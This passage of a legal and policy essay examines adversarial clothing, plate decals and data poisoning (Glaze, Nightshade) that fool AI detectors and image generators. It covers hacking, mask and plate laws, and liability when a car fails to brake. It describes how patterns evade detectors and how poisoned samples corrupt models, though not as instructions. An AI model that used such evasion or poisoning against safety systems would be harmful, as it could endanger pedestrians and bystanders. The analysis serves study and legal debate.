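An accidental effect of this kind is usually small. In Wu and colleagues' digital test, a crop of a Seurat painting lowered a detector's results far less than a computed pattern of the same size. Reflective strips may do more because they can reflect headlights back to the car, which ordinary ink can't do. They are also coarse enough to show up at long range, and bands around the limbs are visible from most directions. Computed prints often work less well at a distance or an angle, and would probably work even less well at night, when a camera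 records less of their detail. The two kinds of clothing may therefore be most dangerous under different conditions.

High-visibility clothing and computed patterns also call for different repairs. A carmaker can collect pictures of people in workwear and retrain its software on them. That repair should last, because safety standards keep the clothing much the same and nobody is redesigning it to beat the update. But an attacker can redesign a computed pattern after every update, much as Zhang and colleagues designed a new outfit to fool their hardened detector. A car that passes a reflective-clothing test after an update may therefore still be vulnerable to a hoodie printed with such a pattern.

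On today's roads, braking systems that accidentally fail to respond to high-visibility clothing are probably a greater danger than clothing designed to fool AI. The accidental failure affects road workers, emergency crews and children walking home from school, many of whom spend time near traffic in the dark. Swearingen's campaign for patterned clothing had just over a thousand backers, and nobody has shown that his garments affect a car's braking.

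Still, the reflective-clothing tests make it harder to accept that adversarial garments matter little because tracking over many frames, extra sensors and cautious planning will correct a fooled detector's mistake before anyone gets hurt. Such mistakes were corrected in Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulations with stop signs, but the Honda, the Mazda and most of ADAC's cars had collisions despite whatever safeguards they had.

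Even though high-visibility clothing can fool a car's detector by chance, a pattern computed to fool detectors may not, because its maker worked against a different detector and the effect may not transfer. The successes of the Subaru and the Mercedes don't show that they would cope with such a pattern either, since a system that handles bright strips may still fail on a busy pattern of colours.

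A direct test would be fairly simple. IIHS could dress the same dummy in a printed outfit, plain clothes, and a random print of similar colours and brightness, and test each by day and by night. Without the random print, a collision might show only that the car has trouble with boldly patterned clothing in general.

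## Is it legal to make, sell and use these tools?

In the United States and most of Europe, it is generally legal to wear or sell a patterned shirt, publish the pattern and cloak your own photographs. Hiding a car's licence plate from cameras is the clearest exception, and posting artwork meant to damage an AI model is the least settled case. Legislators wrote few of the relevant laws with these tools in mind, so legality usually depends on whether an older law against hacking, wearing masks or creating dangerous driving conditions covers them.

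### Is fooling a camera a form of hacking?

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its access offence covers obtaining information from a computer without permission or beyond the permission given. Its damage offence covers knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Courts have read "computer" broadly enough to include a mobile phone, so a street camera or a car would very probably count.

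Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, tried the law on five invented cases:

- An abusive man buys a television advert containing a hidden sound that makes his former partner's voice assistant post her location.
- The founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a rival's plant, and one of the rival's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle.
- A shoplifter wears make-up that makes a store's face recognition take her for someone else.
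- Teenagers label thousands of skateboarding pictures "risk averse" for a lender that crowdsources its training data. One of them, a skateboarder, then gets a loan and defaults.
- An employee in the US queries a drug-dosing model until he can reconstruct the European patient data behind it.

They found reasonable arguments on both sides of each case. The founder arguably transmitted "information" from the sign to the car and endangered the public. If he had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply. Judges have also interpreted the act broadly where safety is at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court treated a radio signal that jammed a police and emergency dispatch system as a transmission.

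On the other side, they note that the founder got past no security, and they think it is a stretch to call a repainted sign a transmission. They cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it register him as the winner. The court did not hold him liable under the CFAA because he hadn't circumvented anything.

Calo and colleagues worry most about how closely the shoplifter's case resembles the founder's. A judge who convicted the founder under the CFAA would struggle to explain why wearing make-up isn't hacking too. Physical harm can't distinguish the two cases, because tricking a car doesn't always hurt anyone and the act doesn't always require harm when the computer belongs to the government. Someone who wore make-up to avoid the cameras at airport security might then be guilty. The act also punishes attempts, so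 wearing the make-up all day might count as an attempt to hack every camera the wearer passed.

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues were more willing to see a violation. They reasoned that a computer converts an image into code, so a prosecutor could argue that stickers on a stop sign transmit code that damages a car. They made the same argument about a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger sum, where the damage is the money lost. But this reasoning treats everything a camera sees as code, including ordinary clothes, so whether wearing them was a crime would depend only on the wearer's intent.

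*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, reaches a different conclusion about evasion. It argues that evasion probably violates neither part of the act, because the attacker bypasses no barrier and a wrong answer leaves the system's data complete and usable. However, its analysis considers a customer who sends altered images to an online service, and doesn't settle what would happen if the wrong answer caused a crash.

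They also predicted that the U.S. Supreme Court would soon read the access offence narrowly, and it did so in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. The case concerned a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, so his improper motive didn't make the search a crime under the CFAA. Project DISCO quotes the Court's test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a given part of a computer. A pedestrian wearing a patterned shirt doesn't enter any part of the camera's computer.

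The ruling also weakens the argument about the cheque. The law firm Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reports that the Court described "damage" and "loss" as technological harms, such as the corruption of files. Neither money paid out on a misread cheque nor a missed pedestrian fits that description well. But *Van Buren* was about the access offence, so the Court didn't need to decide whether a misread sign is damage. The Court's reasoning also helps the founder as much as the shoplifter, so Calo and colleagues' problem remains unsolved. No court appears to have decided whether fooling a camera with clothing, make-up or an altered sign violates the CFAA.

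European law supports the same conclusion as *Van Buren*. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish illegal access that involves getting past a security measure, and to punish "seriously hindering" a system by entering or corrupting data. A shirt doesn't get past a security measure, and missing one shopper hardly counts as a serious hindrance to a camera network. Germany's computer-sabotage law covers entering data with intent to harm someone, but only data that people can't perceive directly. A visible print seems to fall outside it, though a prosecutor could argue that the camera's digital image of the print is covered. European courts don't appear to have ruled on this either.

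### Wearing the garment

Mask laws are a more practical concern than hacking laws, and they mostly apply to covering the face. Virginia makes it a felony to hide a substantial part of one's face in public to conceal one's identity, with exceptions such as holiday costumes and medical masks. A 2010 French law bans clothing intended to conceal the face in public places. Neither law applies to a patterned shirt, which leaves the face bare, but both could apply to a neck gaiter pulled up over the nose, whatever is printed on it.

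Germany's federal assembly law bans people at outdoor demonstrations from wearing attire that is suited to preventing identification and is worn for that purpose. The penalty is up to a year in prison. Some German states have replaced this law with their own versions. Dazzle make-up may defeat face recognition while a police officer can still recognise the wearer. Whether that counts as preventing identification seems to be undecided, so wearing it at a demonstration is legally risky.

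Nobody in the US or Europe has a general duty to be detectable by a camera. Walking past one in adversarial clothing doesn't obstruct an officer in any ordinary sense, though it may attract police attention. In 2019 a man covered his face as he passed a police face-recognition van in Romford, east London. Officers stopped him, photographed him and, after he swore at them, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. If someone wore adversarial clothing during a burglary, a prosecutor could use it as evidence of planning.

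### Selling the clothes and publishing the patterns

The CFAA text in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* makes it an offence to traffic, with intent to defraud, in passwords or similar information that gives unauthorised access to a computer. The EU directive has a similar offence for supplying programs and access codes for use in an attack. Neither offence covers selling a hoodie, because a hoodie is not a program or access code and doesn't give access to a computer. A seller who knows that a particular buyer is planning a crime and helps anyway could still be an accomplice.

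Sellers are more likely to get into legal trouble over their advertising. The US and the EU both ban misleading claims to consumers, and most garments on sale have no published success rate. A shop that promises invisibility to AI therefore takes a greater risk than Weckert, who makes no such promise.

US law strongly protects publishing a pattern or the code that generates it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech covers computer code. But a year later, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because Congress had specifically banned such programs. Congress has passed no such ban on adversarial patterns. In Germany, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that the country's law on hacking tools covers programs made for committing crimes, not every program that could be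 used for one.

Developing the pattern can be legally riskier than publishing it. Copying a detector out of a commercial camera may breach the camera's licence terms, and probing a system that someone else operates may violate the CFAA, which has no exception for research. *Van Buren* reduced the CFAA risk but didn't remove it. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that a footnote in the decision left open whether a contract or policy can make access unauthorised, or whether only a technical barrier can.

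In 2022 the US Justice Department told its lawyers to decline to prosecute good-faith security research, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

### Cloaking photographs and poisoning artwork

Cloaking one's own photographs is probably the legally safest of these acts. People may edit their own pictures and have no duty to supply accurate training data. In the EU, the AI Act has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping since February 2025, so a company that complained about cloaked faces in such a database would be admitting that it had broken the law. The exceptions are narrow. Passport offices reject edited photographs, and a professional portrait may belong to the photographer, so the sitter might need permission to alter it.

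Poisoning is harder to defend legally. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it probably violates the CFAA's damage provision, because it corrupts the model and not just one answer. The 2018 paper gives an example from research in which poisoned medical data changed the dosages of a tenth of patients by 359%.

But both papers describe someone who feeds bad data to a system. Their standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and was repeating racist remarks within 24 hours. An artist who uses Nightshade instead posts a picture on a web page, and a company's software collects it. It is doubtful that the artist has "transmitted" anything to the company's model. Intent is easier to show, at least for Nightshade, which, unlike Glaze, is meant to do damage. As for damage, a generator that has learned to draw cats when asked for dogs is much closer to the corrupted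 files in *Van Buren* than a camera that has missed one shirt is.

A company that took work without permission might still be able to sue if that work spoiled its model, because wrongdoers don't always lose the right to sue over what happens next. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a trespasser won damages from the owners of an empty farmhouse who had rigged a shotgun to its bedroom door. But the court based that decision on the value of human life, so it may not apply to a spoiled model, which is property.

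A company that sued would also face practical obstacles. Calo and colleagues note that CFAA claims generally require at least $5,000 of damage, which retraining a large model would easily exceed. But the company would have to prove that the artist's pictures caused the damage, which would be hard because about 100 poisoned samples can corrupt a model's output for a prompt, and those samples could come from any number of people. The company would also have to reveal where it got the pictures, which might lead to a copyright claim against it.

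The artist can't easily use the CFAA against the scraper, either. In 2022 a federal appeals court reconsidered LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ in light of *Van Buren* and found that collecting public web pages probably isn't unauthorised access.

In the EU, the artist's legal risk may depend largely on whether they have opted out of data mining. The 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online work must be done in machine-readable form. A company that ignored the opt-out had no right to the copy. If the artist hadn't opted out, the company may have copied the picture lawfully, and the German sabotage law becomes more of a threat because a picture file, unlike a printed shirt, is data. Artists can reduce the risk by opting out and stating openly that they have treated their pictures.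 A company that trains on the pictures anyway can hardly claim it was deceived, and if it skips them, the artist gets what Shan called a win.

Posting poisoned work may also breach a contract. The Google terms that Siva Kumar and colleagues used as their model in 2020 forbid users to interfere with or disrupt the service. If an artist has accepted similar terms on a platform that trains its own models on uploads, posting poisoned work there looks more like the Tay case. The platform would usually close the account, or at worst sue for breach of contract. No court in the United States or Europe appears to have ruled on Glaze or Nightshade.

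### Licence plates

Legislators have been much less tolerant of hiding a vehicle. Since 1 October 2025, Florida has treated interference with plate-reading cameras as a crime under two main provisions. The Florida Senate's *Unlawful to alter motor vehicle registration certificates, license plates, temporary license plates* (2025) bans putting any substance, covering or other material on or around a plate if it "interferes with the legibility, angular visibility, or detectability of any feature or detail", or with the ability to record one. The Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) covers any "manual, electronic, or mechanical device" made to be installed on a vehicle to switch, flip or hide plates, or to interfere with their detection or recording.

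The Florida House of Representatives' *Offenses Involving Motor Vehicles* (2025) gives the maximum penalties:

| Offence | Jail or prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly altering a plate, or covering it so that it is harder to read, detect or record | 60 days | $500 |
| Buying or possessing a plate-obscuring device | 60 days | $500 |
| Making, selling or distributing one | 1 year | $1,000 |
| Using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest for it | 5 years | $5,000 |

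Covering a plate had previously been a traffic infraction with a base fine of $60. The House passed the tougher law by 115 votes to 0. The change partly restored older practice, as the offence had carried criminal penalties until October 2010, according to FPCA's *Navigating Floridas License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025), a legal note for the state's police chiefs.

The words "detectability" and "record" matter because they cover a plate that people can read but software can't. The musician and engineer Benn Jordan demonstrated such a plate using a decal of small dots. According to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025), the numbers stay legible even in the camera's pictures, but the software often fails to recognise the object as a plate and doesn't log it. The decal appears to fit the first provision, as "other material" that interferes with detection.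 A defendant could argue that the camera did record the plate, since it is legible in the picture. It is less clear that a sticker is a "device" under the second provision. If it is, selling it would also be a crime. No court appears to have decided either point.

A patterned shirt falls outside both provisions because nobody installs it on a vehicle or a plate. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) describes a shop called Adversarial Fashion, whose prints trigger plate readers and fill their records with junk data. Its clothes also seem to fall outside both provisions, but they might be riskier under the CFAA than a shirt that hides its wearer, because they put false entries into someone else's database. A patterned wrap like the one on Swearingen's Toyota would be less clearly legal in Florida if it surrounded the plate and stopped a camera from reading it.

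Broad wording has caused problems for drivers. In December 2025 police arrested a driver because a decorative frame partly covered the "S" in "Sunshine State". Miami-Dade County alone has issued more than 400 tickets, according to SlashGear's *Lawsuit Could See Florida License Plate Law Declared Unconstitutional*, and the company Ticket Toro is challenging the law there, arguing that it doesn't give drivers fair notice of what it bans. Legislators have since amended the law. The Florida Senate's *SB 488* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026, allows frames and decorative borders under certain conditions. The frame must leave the letters, numbers and registration visible, according to Miami Herald's *DeSantis signs bill clarifying what license-plate frames can and can't cover*. This exception is for frames and does not obviously cover a decal designed to fool software.

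The case for treating plates more strictly than faces is that a plate exists to identify a vehicle. The state requires one because vehicles can kill people, and a witness or a camera may have to read it after a hit-and-run. People don't need a licence or a visible number to walk down a street. Florida still forbids drivers to hide their plates from cameras, but it has also restricted the cameras. At the end of August 2026, its transport department revoked every local police permit for plate readers on state roads and ordered the cameras removed within 30 days, citing misuse and privacy, as Claims Journal's *Florida Bans Flock Cameras, License Plate Readers From State Roads* (2026) reports.

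### The shirt and the altered stop sign

Face recognition software can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked robber, as Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. A court can tell them apart by hearing evidence about what each person intended and could have foreseen.

Purpose and foreseeable effect distinguish the founder in Calo and colleagues' examples from someone who wears anti-surveillance make-up for privacy. The founder alters a public sign that he has no right to touch, wants a car to misread it and can foresee a crash. The make-up wearer changes only their own face and endangers nobody. The shoplifter is guilty of theft, but she also has a right to wear make-up.

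Prosecutors can act on this difference without the CFAA. US states punish people who alter official traffic signs, and Germany punishes dangerous interference with road traffic. In England and Wales, interfering with traffic equipment is an offence when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person, with a maximum sentence of seven years. These laws apply whether the sign misleads a human or a computer. Using them against the founder would avoid the precedent that Calo and colleagues fear, in which a hacking conviction for altering a stop sign leads courts to treat wearing make-up as hacking too.

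Clothing can't be illegal just because it has a harmful effect. Some cars fail to brake for people in reflective workwear, yet German employers have to supply it. The wearer's knowledge and intent matter more. Someone who buys a patterned shirt to avoid a street camera is in a very different position from someone who has read that the shirt fools cars and steps in front of one to make it crash.

The law is less clear on a shirt with a picture of a stop sign, like the one that halted a Waymo car in Arizona. Many US states forbid displaying an imitation of an official sign in view of a road, but legislators wrote those rules for objects beside the road, and no court appears to have applied them to a T-shirt.

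Foreseeability can also change with the evidence. So far, patterned clothing has caused collisions only in simulators, so a buyer or seller can reasonably say they didn't expect a real one. That would be much harder to say if a track test showed that a particular hoodie kept a production car from braking, especially for a company that went on selling the hoodie without a warning.

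## Who is responsible when a car fails to see someone in such clothing?

The car's insurer and maker would probably pay most of the compensation. The wearer might receive less, mainly if they knew the clothing could fool cars. The seller could be liable too, especially if it gave no warning. The designer who published the pattern and the regulator whose tests left out such clothing would probably pay nothing. These are predictions from existing law, because no court appears to have decided a case about adversarial clothing and a crash.

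Suppose the shopper lives in Berlin and, one night in 2027, crosses a lit street in a shirt sold to defeat person detectors. A new car is driving itself at 40 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads, which the system allows. The car doesn't brake. The shopper breaks a hip and loses €100,000, mostly in wages. On its web page, the shop promised protection from AI cameras and didn't mention cars. The pattern came from a designer who had posted it online for free.

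### Who pays first?

In Germany the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes on the road even if nobody made a mistake. The main exception is force majeure, such as a landslide. An injured person wearing such clothing can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer without proving why the car failed to brake. The law caps the total for deaths and injuries at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving system caused the harm.

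A 2018 act has a similar effect in Britain. If a car that the government recognises as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In both countries the insurer can pay less if the victim was partly at fault.

Under these rules, the insurer pays the shopper quickly but will then want to recover the money, first from the car's maker. The maker will probably argue that the shirt was to blame.

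### Did the shirt make a difference?

The shirt matters legally only if the car would have stopped for the same person in plain clothes. Let *b*<sub>plain</sub> be the chance that the car stops for plain clothes in those conditions, and *b*<sub>shirt</sub> the chance that it stops for the shirt. If the shirt never helps the car, then once a crash has happened, the chance that the shirt made the difference is

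$$\frac{b_{\text{plain}}-b_{\text{shirt}}}{1-b_{\text{shirt}}}$$

| Chance of stopping for plain clothes | Chance of stopping for the shirt | Chance that the shirt made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 89% |

An English civil court decides what is more likely than not, so in the second and third rows it would find that the shirt caused the failure. German courts usually require more certainty. A maker whose car is poor at detecting anyone at night would therefore find it hard to blame the shirt, and would have to admit how poor the car's detection is.

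A shopper suing the shop has to show that the shirt hid them from the car, but if they also sue the car maker, it helps to show that the car would have missed them anyway. A lawyer bringing both claims would need to word them carefully so that one doesn't undermine the other.

Most of the evidence is inside the car. Under the European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant with a plausible case can make a company disclose relevant evidence, which could include the recorded images and detection scores. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. According to the directive's preamble, the claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from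 this second presumption. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

### The car maker

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. It counts software as a product, so the company that supplied the person detector could be liable alongside the car maker. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and earlier cars stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

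Each EU country has to write the new rules into its own law. Germany's parliament did so in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put its bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so a shopper hit in Vienna might have to rely on the older Austrian law for a while.

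A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The maker will argue that the public can't expect a car to detect people who dress to defeat its detector. But the car has replaced a human driver, who would probably have noticed a loud shirt on a lit street. The car in Berlin did badly by the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is the standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government is bringing that Act into force in stages.

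The argument is weaker for an ordinary car with AEB, because a human is supposed to be watching the road and the public expects less of a backup. But under the European Union's directive, courts must consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. The preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example, and automatic braking seems to fit too. The shopper can't win just by showing that another company's car would have stopped, because the existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect.

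A warning in the handbook that the system may miss patterned clothing wouldn't help the maker much. According to the preamble to the European Union's product liability law, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The shopper was also crossing the road and had no chance to read the warning.

The maker's best-known defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company knew. The relevant period lasts as long as the maker can still update the software. Thys and colleagues published their printed patch in 2019, and Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated collisions involving a patterned shirt in 2023, so the defence looks weak for a car sold in 2027. Individual countries may also disallow the defence for some products.

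The maker could reply that it knew about such patterns in general but had no way of finding this one. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument under the 1985 rules, in a case where a refilled mineral-water bottle had exploded and injured a child. The drinks company said its checks couldn't have found the fine crack in that bottle. The court refused the defence because everyone in the industry knew that bottles could have such cracks. The defence doesn't cover dangers that are known but hard to remove, and adversarial patterns are now known in the same sense.

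Under the directive, the maker also can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as the shop or the designer, contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness in a product. The maker can pay the shopper and then try to recover a share from the shop.

### The wearer

Under the European Union's directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was personally at fault. The shopper contributed to the accident, but fault means failing to take reasonable care. Someone who bought a shirt to avoid a street camera and never heard that it might affect cars hasn't obviously been careless.

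Cases about dark clothing are the nearest guide. In *Probert v Moore* (2012), a driver hit a 13-year-old girl walking home along an unlit country road at night. The driver's side argued that she should have worn high-visibility clothing or carried a torch. England's High Court did not reduce her damages, although the Highway Code advises pedestrians to wear something reflective in the dark. In *Eagle v Chambers* (2003), a driver hit a 17-year-old walking in the middle of a road at night, and the Court of Appeal cut her share of the blame from 60% to 40%. The judges gave weight to how badly a car can injure a pedestrian.

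An adult in dark clothing who steps out suddenly can still lose a large part of the claim. But courts usually reduce the claim because of how the person crossed, and treat the clothing as one detail. If the shopper crossed properly, the shirt alone would be a weak reason to reduce it.

A human driver can see a loud shirt more easily than black clothing, which helps the shopper's case. But the shopper, unlike someone who buys a black coat, chose the clothing to deceive a machine. If a court thought the shopper should have realised the danger, it might use seat belt cases as a guide. English courts typically deduct 25% from damages when a belt would have prevented the injuries altogether, which would leave the shopper with €75,000.

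The law is much harsher in Virginia, Maryland, North Carolina and Alabama, where a victim whose own carelessness contributed to an accident usually gets nothing in an ordinary negligence claim, however small their share of the blame. In Germany, a child under ten generally isn't responsible for an accident with a car, so the maker couldn't have used the shirt against the shopper if they had been eight years old.

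### The seller and the designer

The shirt is also a product, so whoever made it or put their brand on it could be liable under the European Union's directive. A shop that only resells it is liable mainly if it can't name its supplier within a month. If the maker is outside the EU, the shopper can seek compensation from the importer.

Under the directive, whether a product is defective depends on its safety, so a shirt that hides its wearer from a car may be defective even if it works exactly as the shop promised. A shirt that fails to hide its wearer from a street camera isn't defective, because the directive doesn't compensate for loss of privacy alone. A seller therefore takes on more legal risk as the shirt gets better at hiding its wearer.

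The seller can argue that many ordinary clothes make people harder to see, and that nobody calls a black coat defective. But buyers know that drivers can't easily see black at night, and they have no reason to know that a car's software could fail to detect someone in a bright shirt. So the shopper's best claim against the seller may be that the seller didn't warn them.

US courts often judge such omissions by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

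$$B<PL$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the reduction in the chance of an accident and *L* the size of the loss. If a label adds 5 cents to the price of a shirt and a crash costs €100,000, the label is worthwhile if it prevents one crash for every two million shirts. Even the evidence from simulators is surely enough to justify 5 cents.

The warning label would help the seller more than it would help other people. Buyers who had read it could no longer claim ignorance, so some of the blame would shift to them, but a cyclist hurt in the same crash would have had no warning.

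The designer faces much less legal risk. Under the preamble to the European Union's product liability directive, information isn't a product. Neither is the content of a digital file, unless the file controls a machine that makes a physical object, such as a 3D printer. That exception probably doesn't cover a picture of a pattern, but it might cover a file that runs an industrial knitting machine. Even then, the directive covers only files supplied commercially, and this designer gave the pattern away. A designer who had sold it to the shirt's maker would face more risk, because the directive can treat intangible items built into a product as components.

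US courts have also been reluctant to hold people liable for what they publish. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became so ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable. The outcome can change if the publisher intends the harm. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals. A court could likewise allow a suit against a designer who advertised a pattern as a way to make cars hit people.

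### The driver, the operator and the regulator

The person reading in the driver's seat probably did nothing wrong. German law lets drivers turn their attention away from the road while an approved automated system is driving, provided they stay ready to take over when the system prompts them to or when something is obviously wrong. The car gave no such prompt here, so this driver has a good argument against German law's presumption that the driver was at fault. Britain's 2024 act would also protect the driver from prosecution for how the car drove itself.

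Drivers must constantly supervise a driver-assistance system, so they would probably share the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family.

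A carmaker can be held partly responsible for a crash even when the driver was careless. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

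A robotaxi has no driver, but Germany requires its keeper to appoint a technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres or switch the system off remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every street, so they wouldn't normally be at fault for missing the shopper, but they might be if they had ignored a series of reports that the fleet had trouble with patterned clothing.

Claims against a driver or operator for carelessness depend on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made fault involving AI easier to prove. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for such a law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided on the issue.

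The regulator approved the car after tests that included nobody in adversarial clothing, but suing the regulator would be difficult. In Germany, the shopper would have to show that officials breached a duty owed to the shopper personally, not just to the public. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court blocked claims over an airliner that the government had certified without inspecting the waste bin where a fire later started, because the law protected officials' decisions about how to use limited inspection time.

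The gap in the tests doesn't protect the car maker from liability. Under the European Union's directive, a car that fails a mandatory safety requirement is presumed defective, but meeting every requirement is no defence unless the requirement itself caused the defect.

### Changing the facts

Suppose a researcher had sent the maker a video of the shirt defeating this model of car. The shopper's €100,000 wouldn't change, because the maker is liable whether or not it was careless. But the maker could no longer argue the defect was impossible to discover, and it couldn't blame the lack of an update that it could have supplied. The directive doesn't require companies to issue updates, but it makes them liable for defects that a safety update would have removed.

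The managers might also face prosecution. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers who had kept selling a leather spray after customers reported breathing problems. The maker also couldn't dismiss the shirt as somebody else's product. In a 1986 case about a Honda motorcycle, the same court held that a manufacturer may have to watch for dangers from accessories made by other companies. A shirt isn't an accessory to a car, but a maker that has seen the video already knows about the danger.

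If the shopper had seen the video, the deduction could be large, depending largely on how they behaved. Someone who knows the risk and crosses on a green signal has risked their own safety but obeyed the law. Someone who steps out to test whether the car will stop would probably recover little, and someone who wants it not to stop should recover nothing.

Suppose the car notices the shopper at the last moment, swerves and hits a cyclist. The maker must compensate the cyclist in full, because the cyclist did nothing wrong and the shopper is a third party to the claim. The same applies to a passenger injured by the swerve. Either victim could also sue the shopper for negligence, but would have a realistic chance only if the shopper knew or should have known about the danger. After paying, the maker or insurer could seek a contribution from the shopper under national law. If the shopper has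 no money or insurance, the maker bears the loss.

The last case is a road worker wearing a compulsory reflective jacket instead of a patterned shirt. The worker followed the law and can't be at fault for wearing it. The jacket's maker also has a good defence, because the directive excuses a defect that results from complying with legal requirements. The car's maker has hardly any defence, because workwear is much easier to foresee than a privacy garment, and after the IIHS and ADAC results no company can say that the problem was unknown. Germany's statutory accident insurance would normally pay the worker and could then pursue the car maker, since the directive lets those who take over a victim's claim bring it.

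If the same car also misses people in standard workwear such as the jacket, the carmaker has a weaker case for blaming the shirt, because the car's trouble with unusual clothing extends well beyond a trick by privacy activists.

### Who ought to bear the cost?

Liability law often puts the cost of accidents on whoever could have prevented them most cheaply, an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Unlike a pedestrian, the car maker chose the sensors and software, can test them, can update every car at once, and can spread the cost of accidents over everyone who buys its cars.

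The shopper could have prevented the crash simply by wearing a different shirt, whereas the maker may never finish its repairs if designers keep finding new patterns. That is a good reason to hold the shopper responsible if they knew which cars the shirt fools, but most wearers don't know and can't find out by looking at a passing car. Wearers who change shirts also give up the privacy they wanted. And making cars less dependent on one fragile detector may also protect people in dark coats and reflective trousers.

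Wearers who know the risk have a duty to the people around them. A passenger or cyclist never agreed to join someone else's protest against street cameras. Wearers could reply that the car created most of the danger. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people should pay for harm when they impose a greater risk on others than others impose on them. Drivers impose such a risk on pedestrians, and a shirt adds little to the risk drivers face. This argument is strong against the car maker but weak against a cyclist, who was not driving, especially if the wearer could have covered the shirt with a plain jacket before crossing.

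#### Hiding from the powerful

Brunton and Nissenbaum, in *Obfuscation*, defend people who protect their privacy by feeding misleading or confusing data to those who watch them. They argue that companies and governments know a great deal about ordinary people, who know little about them and can't realistically opt out. They conclude that the weaker side is justified in obfuscating even when this harms the stronger side's interests. HyperFace's decoy faces fit their description of obfuscation better than a shirt that hides its wearer, but much of the argument covers both.

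The argument relies on John Rawls, the political philosopher who held that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. *Remain in light*, a review of the book, finds more insight in its use of Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when they live under someone else's arbitrary will. On either view, the shopper has a good case against the owner of the street camera but no case against the cyclist, who isn't the more powerful party.

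Brunton and Nissenbaum also set ethical limits. A legitimate aim is necessary but doesn't justify every method. To judge whether obfuscators exploit other people, they ask whether the tool is freely available to everyone and whether people who don't use it are left no worse off. A shirt that meets the second condition when worn on the pavement might not meet it in the road. Issues in Science and Technology's *Hiding in Plain Sight* lists the four ethical objections that their book answers: dishonesty, waste, free riding and data pollution. The list doesn't include physical injury, so the book's defence needs a further condition to cover clothes that might affect cars.

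*Privacy's Trust Gap* argues that obfuscation is at best second to rules and designs that make organisations protect people's privacy. Brunton and Nissenbaum agree that the law will probably settle these questions eventually, but they think it moves too slowly to leave people with nothing in the meantime. That is a fair reply when the only harm is a few false entries in an advertiser's database, but it becomes less convincing as the risk of injuring a bystander rises.

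#### Lessons from the law of war

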